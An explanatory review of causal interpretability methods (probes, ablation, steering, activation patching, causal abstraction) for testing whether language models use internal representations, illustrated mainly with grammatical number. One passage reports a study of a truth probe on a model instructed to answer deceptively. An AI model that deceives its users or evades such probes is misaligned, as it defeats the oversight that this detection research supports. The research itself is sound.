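# Causal tests of whether language models use their internal representations, from grammatical number to beliefs

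## Reading a property from a model and showing that the model uses it

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers can often recover facts about the text from these numbers alone, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a statement is true, but this does not show that the model uses those facts. To find out whether it does, researchers change the numbers while the model is running and compare the new output with the output they predicted. These experiments are causal tests of internal representations. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

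### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To write longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

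Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer does two jobs. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector; each adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

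h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

The model computes its prediction only from the last token's final vector. After "The dog near the trees", the choice between "is" and "are" therefore depends on the vector at "trees". The information that the subject is singular comes from "dog", so attention has to carry it to "trees", and an experimenter can interfere with that transfer.

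### Probes and directions

If activations for plural nouns tend to fall on one side of the space and those for singular nouns on the other, the line from one group to the other is a direction for number. The individual entries of the vector have no special status in the residual stream, so the direction can combine all of them in any proportion. The linear representation hypothesis is that models store properties along such directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some properties are stored this way, from a strong version, that all are. There is considerable support for the weak version, but there are well-documented counterexamples to the strong one.

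To look for a direction, researchers run the model on labelled sentences, save the activations from one layer and fit a small classifier, a probe, to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W·h + b),

where h is the activation, W and b are the fitted numbers, and g turns the result into a label. The probe never sees the prompt. If it does well on sentences outside its training set, the property is decodable from the activation. One precaution concerns the probe itself, since a flexible classifier can memorise accidental patterns. Researchers therefore train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first.

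Herrmann and Levinstein explain probes with a picture in which activations have two dimensions instead of thousands. The following example does the same for grammatical number, with invented figures. Suppose that at some layer the activation for a subject noun is a pair (a, b), where a is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and b is 1 if the written word ends in "s" and −1 if it does not. So "dogs" gives (1, 1) and "dog" gives (−1, −1). Suppose too that the later layers choose only between "is" and "are", and do so by computing 2a, so b has no effect on the verb. The probability of "are" is then 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), which is 88 per cent for "dogs" and 12 per cent for "dog".

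### Decodable and unused

Suppose a researcher who knows none of this collects ordinary nouns (dogs, keys, tables and their singulars) and trains a probe to predict number. A probe that reads only a is always right, but so is one that reads only b, because the plurals in this collection are exactly the words ending in "s". Number can therefore be decoded perfectly from b, even though the model doesn't use b to choose the verb.

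Better data would reveal this mistake, because a probe on b misclassifies both "children", at (1, −1), and "bus", at (−1, 1). But suppose the activation had a third entry that equaled a for every noun in the language, and that no later layer read it. A probe on that entry would pass any test of accuracy, even though the model would not use the entry.

Trained networks retain information that their task gives them no reason to keep. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version used only sentence pairs in which every subject was singular, so that number could not help with the task. A probe still recovered subject number from one such network with 78.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. For a network of the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample, the accuracy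 was 81.5 per cent. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 69 per cent, still well above chance. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the networks also encoded whether a string contained a randomly inserted "c", although the right answer depended only on the first letter. These were small networks of an older design than the transformer, but in any network a high probe score is compatible with the property not being used at all.

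### Ablation, steering and patching

An intervention changes the activation and lets the rest of the computation run on. There are three basic forms.

Ablation removes the information about a property. If w is the direction a probe has found, the simplest version deletes the part of the activation that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, with a number α that sets the strength:

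h̃ = h + αv.

Patching takes a value from another run of the model. Researchers can replace the whole activation h with the activation h* from the other run, or only the part along w:

h̃ = h + ((h* − h)·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Here is how each intervention affects "dogs" in the invented model, where the probability of "are" starts at 88 per cent. Steering uses α = −2 and a direction of length one, and the patch comes from a run on "dog".

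| Intervention | Along a | Probability of "are" | Along b | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, 1) | 50% | (1, 0) | 88% |
| Steering | (−1, 1) | 12% | (1, −1) | 88% |
| Patching | (−1, 1) | 12% | (1, −1) | 88% |

A probe could not distinguish the two entries, but every intervention does. Ablation leaves the model with no preference between the verbs, whereas steering and patching produce a particular new preference, which is harder to predict. Steering and patching agree here only because of the choice of α. With α = −10, steering would change the activation to (−9, 1), which no noun in this model produces. Patching along a always uses a value from a real input.

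The example also shows how a direction can be partly right. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation for singulars from the average for plurals. For the researcher's list of nouns, this gives (2, 2). Subtracting it from "dogs" switches the verb to "is", but the half of the change along b has no effect on the verb. Ablating the same direction from "children", at (1, −1), changes nothing, because that activation has no component along it, even though the model is using number there. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that in real models, an unchanged output after ablation does not establish that the information was unused, because the model may hold another copy or reach the same result by another path.

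Researchers can use these tools to measure the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active parts. Then they ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only 11 to 14 per cent. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6 per cent, and random ones 1 per cent. When the team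 chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller, with features that ranked high on both flipping 12 per cent and those that ranked high for the probe alone flipping 8.5 per cent. The features closest to the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but closeness to the probe was a poor guide to the size of a feature's effect.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap between reading a property and steering with it across eight saved training stages of six Pythia models, an open family that runs from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. From the earliest stage, a probe could read the target property almost perfectly. Xun pushed activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of pushes of the same size in random directions. The probe's direction did no better than the random control in 43 of the 48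 combinations of model and stage, and in four others it made the answer worse. The test was narrow because it used one push along one line at one layer, and the models may have used the property through some other part of the activation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction that works for reading a property also works for steering.

The gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares four models on the relation between a concept and the broader one above it. The relation could be decoded from all four, but edits based on the decoded directions had a fairly strong effect on the predicted word in two Llama models and often only a weak one in Qwen3 14B.

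### Changing the prompt and changing the activation

A much simpler experiment that looks like a causal test of the same thing is to replace "dog" with "dogs" in "The dog near the trees" and see whether the model switches from "is" to "are". This is an intervention of a kind, and it is useful. Millière classes such work as behavioural. It usually uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under study. If the verb switches, the model responds to number or to something correlated with number.

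Changing a word in the input and seeing the verb switch does not show which internal state is responsible. In the invented model, the new word moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Both entries change, so the switch is not evidence for one over the other. In a real transformer, the new word can alter the activations at its own position and at every later position, in every layer, and any of these might carry information about number to the verb.

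An activation edit changes a model's internal state while keeping the prompt fixed. The model processes "The dog near the trees" normally up to a chosen layer, where the researcher changes the activation at "dog", perhaps only along one direction, and lets the later layers continue. If the model now prefers "are", the change of verb must have come through that activation, since nothing else was different when the computation resumed. The result is specific to a layer and a position. If the researcher edits "dog" after attention has already carried the number forward, the verb will stay the same.

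Prompt edits and activation edits are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the first to make the second. A patch copies activations from a second run, which researchers produce by changing the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of", offers the same list of possible answers after both, and patches activations between the runs across blocks of layers and token positions. Most of these patches left the answer unchanged, but patches at certain places changed it every time. Changing the prompt alone could not have shown where patches affect the answer. Direction-finding also relies on prompt edits, because researchers get the average difference between plural and singular activations by running the model on both kinds of sentence.

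Prompt edits also supply the scale for judging an activation edit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters in words, makes a corrupted version of each prompt by changing the word, the target letter or both. It then patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and computes

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

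where each term measures how well the model does on the clean prompt's correct answer. A value of 1 means that the patch had the full effect of changing the prompt back, and 0 means that it had none. If changing the prompt makes no difference in the first place, the denominator is zero and there is no behaviour to trace.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that writing clean activations into the corrupted run tests which states are enough to restore the behaviour, while writing corrupted activations into the clean run tests which states the behaviour needs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping tokens to create the corrupted run, on tentative evidence that some other methods push the model into states outside its normal range, where the results may be unreliable.

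These tests require the researcher to know how the output should change if the model uses the representation. This is easy for grammatical number. Herrmann and Levinstein take the prompt "People", after which a model will probably favour "are" over "is". If a researcher edits the representation from plural to singular, "is" should become the more likely word. The philosopher Harding's criteria for representation include a similar requirement, that the model use the state in the right way for its task. For number, grammar determines the right way. Predicting the output is harder when an edit makes the model mark a true statement as false, because a model that aims to inform its reader and one that aims to deceive would both rely on that mark but write different things. Researchers have to make this prediction before they edit any activations, and it gets harder with each kind of representation.

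## What an intervention must do to show use

If an edit to an activation changes a model's output, the model may have been using the property the edit targeted, or the edit may have damaged something else. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out conditions for telling these cases apart. No experiment fully meets them, but they give a standard for comparing experiments.

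### Three criteria for representation

Harding considers a system that performs a task, which she defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She divides the system at an activation. The upstream part turns an input s into the activation h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. In a language model, these are the layers before and after the chosen point. (For a transformer this is a simplification, because the later layers also receive the activations of other tokens.) The activations represent a property Z, such as the number of the subject, if they meet three criteria:

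- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent Z wrongly.

The criteria come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

Information is the easiest to test. The relevant quantity is the mutual information,

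I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences is evidence that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A good probe is enough to meet this criterion, but the other two require interventions.

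### Ablate, control, modify and correct

To test for use, an experimenter has to reduce the information that an activation carries about Z, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. But an activation is a list of numbers, and it isn't obvious what "reduce the information" or "otherwise unchanged" means for such a list. A single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it, and the later layers never produce a label such as "singular" that an experimenter could inspect.

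Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. Here a probe g gives a probability for each label. To qualify, it must predict well on new data and be a plausible guess at how the later layers decode the property. Harding suggests, tentatively, that it should be linear and no larger than it needs to be. The uncertainty of a probe's prediction p is its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

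where the sum runs over the labels z. A prediction of 99 per cent singular has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and an even split has 1 bit. If h̃ is the activation after the edit, the ablate condition is

H(g(h̃)) > H(g(h)) for every qualifying probe g for Z.

The inequality means that every probe for the property becomes less certain. It is weaker than it looks, since it also allows an edit that changes a probe's output from 99 per cent singular to 98 per cent plural, because the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.14 bits.

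To say what "otherwise unchanged" means, Harding uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log₂(p(z) / q(z)).

It is zero when the two are identical. The control condition is

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(h̃)) ≈ 0 for every other property Y and every qualifying probe g_Y for it.

Probes for all other properties, such as tense, topic and sentence structure, give nearly the same predictions after the edit as before. An ablate intervention is an edit that meets both conditions.

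In the invented model, ablating the first entry of "dogs" reduces the number probe, which reads that entry, to even odds. It doesn't affect the probe for a final "s", which reads the second entry. Ablating the average-difference direction, (2, 2), changes "dogs" from (1, 1) to (0, 0). This reduces the probe for a final "s" to even odds as well, so the edit fails the control condition.

An experimenter may also want to replace a label instead of blurring it. If q is the distribution that the probes should now predict, the modify condition is

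D_KL(q ‖ g(h̃)) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h)) for every qualifying probe g for Z.

Under this condition, every probe's output moves closer to the target. When the target is "certainly plural", the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to "plural". Raising that probability from 1 to 90 per cent reduces the divergence from 6.64 bits to 0.15. A modify intervention meets both this condition and the control condition.

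A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the true label. Changing the subject of "the man with the children" from singular to plural is a modify intervention but not a correct one, because the subject is singular.

Deleting a direction is an attempt at an ablate intervention, while steering and patching are attempts at modify interventions. Patching seems to need no probes, because copying an activation between runs on two prompts that differ only in number should change only number. Harding points out that this assumes the model represented number correctly in the run that supplied the activation, and represented everything else the same way in both runs. The second assumption can fail because prompts that look alike to a person can produce quite different activations.

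### The output must change in the expected way

Under Harding's test, a model uses a representation if ablating it makes the output worse "in an expected way". An anonymous referee suggested the quoted condition and an example in which a model must supply the verb after "the man with the children". Here are the model's probabilities before an edit and two possible results of that edit.

| | "is" | "are" | "was" | "were" |
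|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| One possible result | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Another possible result | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The even split between "is" and "are" supports the claim that the model was using number, because the edit was meant to remove information about number and the model no longer prefers either of two verbs that differ only in number. The switch to "was" doesn't support the claim, because the model still prefers the singular verb by 99 to 1. It apparently still has the information about number, and the edit has affected tense instead.

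The probability of the original answer, "is", falls to 50 per cent in one case and to zero in the case with the irrelevant change, so a score based only on damage would wrongly rank the irrelevant change as the stronger evidence. Harding treats an unexpected change as a sign that the edit failed the control condition.

The expected effect of an intervention depends on the task. If the model has to supply a past-tense verb such as "walked", which has the same form in the singular and plural, ablating number should not change the verb, however well the model represents number. If the model is told to write ungrammatical sentences, it would still need number, but editing its representation of the subject from singular to plural should change its verb from "are" to "is". The activation and the edit could be the same in all these cases, so we can predict the effect only if we specify the task.

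Harding stipulates the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes every finding less general, since researchers can conclude only that a model represents number for a particular task. This is a real limitation, though researchers can recover some generality by repeating the test on other tasks. But an intervention can't test a claim about use unless the claim specifies a task, because otherwise it implies nothing about the output.

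The stipulation is also less simple than it sounds. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that researchers often have only a vague, partial description of a task that extends well beyond the examples they have tried.

### How experiments approximate the conditions

No experiment meets Harding's conditions exactly, partly because nobody knows how the later layers decode a property. The ablate condition covers every plausible probe, but a researcher can train only some of them. If the later layers decode number in a way those probes miss, the verb can stay the same after the ablation even though the model uses number. Harding recommends training several successful probes, requiring the condition to hold for all of them, and treating them as a sample of all plausible probes. Researchers can also set random parts of the activation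 to zero while training a probe, so that the probe can't rely on one copy of the information and is more likely to find the others.

The control condition is harder to approximate because one activation carries many properties at once. Harding gives the example of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words, completing "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" or "wave". Suppose an edit meant to remove number leaves BERT giving the two forms roughly equal probability, as predicted. The same edit may also have disrupted BERT's analysis of which words belong together. The probabilities might then be roughly equal because BERT can no longer identify which noun is the subject, even if it never used the number information.

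Researchers can't train a probe for every property, so they have to choose which ones to control for. Harding suggests starting with those that appear in rival explanations of the behaviour, and controlling for too many rather than too few, since probes take little compute to train and controlling for an irrelevant property does no harm. For properties that nobody has thought of, the best protection is to make the smallest edit that meets the ablate or modify condition.

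Even a careful edit disturbs other properties a little. To judge whether the disturbance is too large, researchers compare the edit with random edits of the same size. If an edit to number shifts a probe for tense no more than random edits do, any edit of that size would probably cause the shift. The same comparison works for the model's output. If ablating number lowers the probability of "is" from 99 to 50 per cent and random edits of the same size leave it near 99, the size of the edit doesn't explain the drop.

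Beating a random control is fairly easy, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so intervening on it barely affects most of what the model uses. A direction for tense would easily beat it too. The comparison shows that the chosen direction matters to the model, but not that it matters because it represents number.

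An edit to grammatical number should not change predictions that don't depend on number. After "The capital of France is", for example, the model should still predict "Paris". If the answer changes, the edit has probably interfered with something else. Researchers can also choose prompts that separate two properties that usually occur together. Plural nouns usually end in "s", but "children" is plural without a final "s" and "bus" is singular with one. When two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit separates them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activation represents.

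Edits to early layers are also harder to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the edit or amplify its effect until the output is strange. Harding suggests tracking the effect through each later layer by using the model's own final step to convert that layer's activation into a prediction of the next word.

### Causal abstraction

Harding's conditions concern one property at a time and leave the experimenter to decide what change to expect. Causal abstraction, described in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is a method for calculating that change. Researchers write a small causal model of how the task might be done, match its variables to places in the network, then patch both to see whether they respond the same way.

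Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, then adds z. The causal model has a variable for x + y, and the researchers guess that a certain activation in the network holds this sum. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace that activation with the one from a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, x + y changes from 3 to 9 while z stays at 3, so the answer should be 12. If the network also gives 12, the patch has worked as predicted. An answer of 6 would mean that replacing the activation made no difference, and 15 would mean that the activation carried the whole source input.

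Networks seldom match a causal model on every pair of inputs, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure how often they do. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy. For n inputs and one aligned variable, it is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [C(b, s) = N(b, s)].

Here b is the base input and s is the source input. C(b, s) is the causal model's output for b when the variable is set to its value for s, and N(b, s) is the network's output for b after the matching patch from s. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. When there are too many pairs to test, researchers test a random sample.

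We can work this out by hand with four nouns from the invented model: "dogs" (1, 1), "children" (1, −1), "dog" (−1, −1) and "bus" (−1, 1). The causal model has one variable, the number of the noun, which determines the verb, so a patch should always produce the verb that agrees with the source noun. The nouns form 16 ordered pairs. In 8 of them the two nouns differ in number, so the verb should change. The table gives the results for three guesses about where the network holds number, counting a tie between "is" and "are" as a failure.

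| Patch along | All pairs correct | Correct when the verb should change |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | 16 of 16 (100%) | 8 of 8 |
| Second entry | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0 of 8 |
| Average-difference direction, (2, 2) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 8 |

Patching the second entry has no effect, which is correct whenever both nouns have the same number, so it scores 50 per cent. The average-difference direction also scores 50 per cent overall. Patching it works between "dog" and "dogs", but patching "children" from "bus" changes nothing, because neither activation has a component along (2, 2). A wrong hypothesis can therefore get a respectable overall score. Geiger and colleagues concentrated on what they call impactful pairs, for which the causal model predicts a changed output.

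The score can also reveal a difference that no test of ordinary behaviour would find. Geiger and colleagues constructed a tiny network that takes two inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and should answer "true" only if both are. It computes two intermediate values,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take the base (false, true), where h₂ is 0.5, and patch in h₁ from the source (true, false), where it is 0.45. The causal model now has two true values and gives "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it answers "false". Over both variables, 6 of the 32 patches fail in this way, and the score is 81.25 per cent. The network gets the right answers without keeping its two inputs separate in the way that the hypothesis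 requires. A single step of training on the patched cases raised the score to 100 per cent and left all four ordinary answers as they were.

Geiger and colleagues compared probes with patches on a real task. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using complicated sentences built from words such as "every", "some" and "not". BERT answered 88 per cent of a difficult test set correctly. They hypothesised that it works out the relation between the objects of the two sentences (between "no bread" and "some bread", say) as an intermediate step, and tested this with 1,000 sentence pairs and a million combinations of base and source. Probes found the relation at nearly every location tested, but patches had the predicted effect at only a few. The causal model matched BERT on only some subsets of the examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024)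 treats such a partial match as an approximate explanation of the network, with the score measuring how good the approximation is.

A variable can correspond to directions in an activation instead of particular entries. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) discusses a network trained on a task with two pairs of shapes, in which the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious causal model checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers found these two intermediate results in the network by learning a rotation of its activations to identify the relevant directions. It is difficult to decide how much freedom to allow in this search, because without limits a researcher can match almost any network to any algorithm.

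### When an activation is wrong

Measures of information can show that an activation varies with a property, but not that the activation ever misrepresents it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about what interpretability researchers could learn from philosophy, gives the example of a person who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If a mental state represents whatever it correlates with, this person's state represents "horse, or cow at night". That description fits the animal outside, so the person has made no mistake. The same problem arises with probes. If an activation is high for horses and for some cows, we can't tell from the probe's training data whether the activation represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents a mixed category and is always right.

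Harding answers this by looking at how well the system performs its task. An activation misrepresents Z if an intervention that moves the probes towards the true label, and leaves other properties alone, improves the output in an expected way. Suppose that BERT has to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher edits the activation until probes for part of speech identify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT now gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the result supports the explanation. If its judgement doesn't change, the error probably has another cause.

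The same reasoning applies to the cow, at least for a system whose task is to name animals in photographs. If the activation represents "horse", it is wrong about this photograph, and correcting it should change the answer to "cow". If it represents "horse, or cow at night", it is already right and needs no correction. An improvement after the edit is evidence that the later layers were using the activation as a sign of a horse. A commenter on the dialogue similarly proposes that the perception is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. The dialogue describes another answer, that an activation represents whatever training optimised it to respond to. Testing that would require evidence about the model's training as well as its present behaviour.

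Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a criterion. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts it along with the other two criteria. *Representation in large language models* rejects it, replying that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation.

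Causal abstraction faces a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs, as in the task with shapes, and gets one input wrong because its internal state marks two different things as the same. A researcher would naturally say that the network follows a simple causal model and has misrepresented this pair. But a second causal model, with an exception for that one input, matches the network perfectly, and under that model there is no internal error. To call the state a misrepresentation, the researcher has to prefer the less accurate model. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to do so. The larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler model may better predict the network's behavior on new inputs.

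Whether a language model has made an error can depend on its task. One speaker in the dialogue observes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words well. If the task is to answer questions truthfully, an edit that replaces this with a true statement improves the output, and so is evidence of misrepresentation. If the task is to continue a pamphlet by someone who believes the earth is flat, the same edit makes the output worse.

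## Grammatical number: turning a plural subject into a singular one

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "the keys near the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun an attractor when it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does here.

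A model that copied the number of the last noun would get this sentence wrong. If a model regularly writes "are" here, information about the number of "keys" must have reached the point where the model predicts the verb. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues chose number for this reason in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). Good performance on the task shows that a model uses number in some form, so an experiment only has to find where and how the model encodes it.

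Researchers can predict the change, from "are" to "is", before the experiment without knowing anything else about the model. They can also tell from the model's accuracy whether an edit has erased number or reversed it. The model should get about 50 per cent of the verbs right if number has been erased, and almost none if it has been reversed.

### Correcting a recurrent network

Some early work used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state from each word to the next. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested one on 41 sentences with at least three words between the subject and the verb, and on 369 nonsense versions that kept the grammar but swapped in random words. Probes showed that when the network chose the wrong verb, it had often stored the subject's number badly from the start, before any attractor appeared.

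They therefore stopped the network just after the subject and used the probes to correct its state. If L is a probe's error, measured against the true number of the verb, the correction is

h̃ = h − η ∂L/∂h, with η = 0.5.

The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so subtracting it moves the activation a small step towards the right label. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Without the correction, it scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". With the correction, it scored "suggests" clearly higher, and its scores for the words in between hardly changed.

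The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent for the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent for the nonsense ones. The test was small, and these gains amount to three more correct verbs in the 41 original sentences and 18 more in the 369 nonsense ones. The improvement was in the predicted direction and of the kind that Harding's criterion of misrepresentation requires, but most of the network's errors remained.

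### Erasing number from BERT, layer by layer

Lasri and colleagues studied BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in blanked-out words by attending to the words on both sides. Given "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go". At each layer, they trained a linear probe for number, removed the direction it found, and repeated this on what was left until they could no longer extract number. They did this at the subject noun and, in separate runs, at the blank.

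Erasing number at the noun in layers up to the eighth made BERT worse at choosing the verb, but erasing it there in later layers had no effect. Erasing it at the blank made BERT worse only after the ninth layer. In the upper layers, then, BERT chooses the verb from information that has already reached the blank. A probe could still read the noun's number almost perfectly from the noun's own activation in every layer, including the last few, where BERT no longer uses the information at the noun to choose the verb.

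BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from the noun, or the noun directions from the blank, hardly worsened its choice of verb. These erasures are a useful control because they would also have worsened the choice if removing any handful of directions were enough to do so.

To see how information about the noun's number reaches the blank, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention across ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the blank from attending to the noun, but by up to about 40 when they stopped every token from doing so. Much of the information must therefore reach the blank through other words.

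The route can be more direct in a simpler model. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small test of a two-layer transformer on artificial sentences in which the subject is the only clue to the verb. In three training runs, blocking the attention link between the subject and the verb in a single layer reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. In a fourth run, this required blocking the link in both layers.

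### Pushing activations across the boundary

Erasing number shows that BERT needs the information. Reversing it is more demanding, because the later layers have to treat the edited activation as they would one for the opposite number. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to reverse number in sentences such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy". They masked the main verb and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "is" and "are".

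They first looked for the directions that encode number, using iterative nullspace projection, the procedure behind the erasures of Lasri and colleagues. For one layer, it works like this:

1. Collect activations at the subject's position, from equal numbers of singular and plural sentences. Hao and Linzen used 4,000.
2. Train a linear probe to tell singular from plural. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the first direction, b₁.
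3. Delete the part of every activation that lies along b₁, and train a new probe on what remains. This gives b₂, which is perpendicular to b₁.
4. Repeat until there are k directions. Here k was at most 8, out of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations.

The nullspace of a probe is the set of activations for which its weighted sum is zero, and step 3 moves every activation into it. The repetition matters because a network can hold the same information more than once. Suppose one entry of an activation always gives the noun's number, and a second gives it correctly for nine nouns in ten. If the first probe uses only the first entry, then after that entry is deleted the next probe can still reach 90 per cent accuracy by using the second, which must also be deleted to reduce a probe to guessing.

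The edit itself is

h̃ = h − α Σⱼ (h·bⱼ) bⱼ,

where the sum runs over the k directions. It multiplies the activation's coordinate along each direction by 1 − α. A coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0 when α is 1, which is ablation, and −0.5 when α is 2, which is its mirror image on the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. When α is 5, it becomes −2.

Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb 91.7 per cent of the time. After an edit to every token at layer 8, with α = 5 and k = 8, it chose the wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time. Damage alone can't explain this, because a model with no information about number would be wrong about half the time. The large α is a weakness of the experiment, because it moves an activation to the other side of the boundary and four times as far from it as before, which may be further than any real sentence would. Hao and Linzen chose this setting because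 it had the largest effect, but they report a weaker version of the same pattern for α = 2 and α = 3.

The best place for the edit changed from layer to layer. It also depended on whether the sentence contained another clue to the subject's number, such as the singular verb "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy".

| Layer | Edited position | Verbs BERT got right |
|---|---|---|
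| 0 to 6, no other clue | Subject | Almost none |
| 0 to 6, second verb as a clue | Subject | No change |
| 8, all sentences | Subject | 57.5% |
| 8, all sentences | Every token | 15.4% |
| 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject | Subject or every token | No change |
| 12, directions learned at the verb | Blank | 7.6% |

When the subject is the only word that shows the number, the model's choice of a singular or plural verb for the blank depends entirely on the activation at the subject's position in the lower layers. When another verb also shows the number, the information is spread over several positions, and even editing the activations at both the subject and that verb has no effect. By the top layers, the information about number has moved to the position of the blank.

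The edits in layers 10 to 12 failed because Hao and Linzen had looked for the directions at the wrong token. They could easily have concluded instead that these layers don't use a linear encoding of number, so they say that their method can't prove that a model doesn't use one. They found much the same positive result in 25 versions of BERT that had started training from different random values.

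They also checked for side effects by editing words other than nouns and verbs. Edits along the number directions did not make BERT any worse at predicting those words, while edits along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8. This comparison is not decisive, because the number edits may have been much smaller than the random ones. The size of an edit is proportional to the part of the activation that already lies along the chosen directions, and a word such as "happy" may have little activation along the number directions.

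### Finding number with sparse autoencoders

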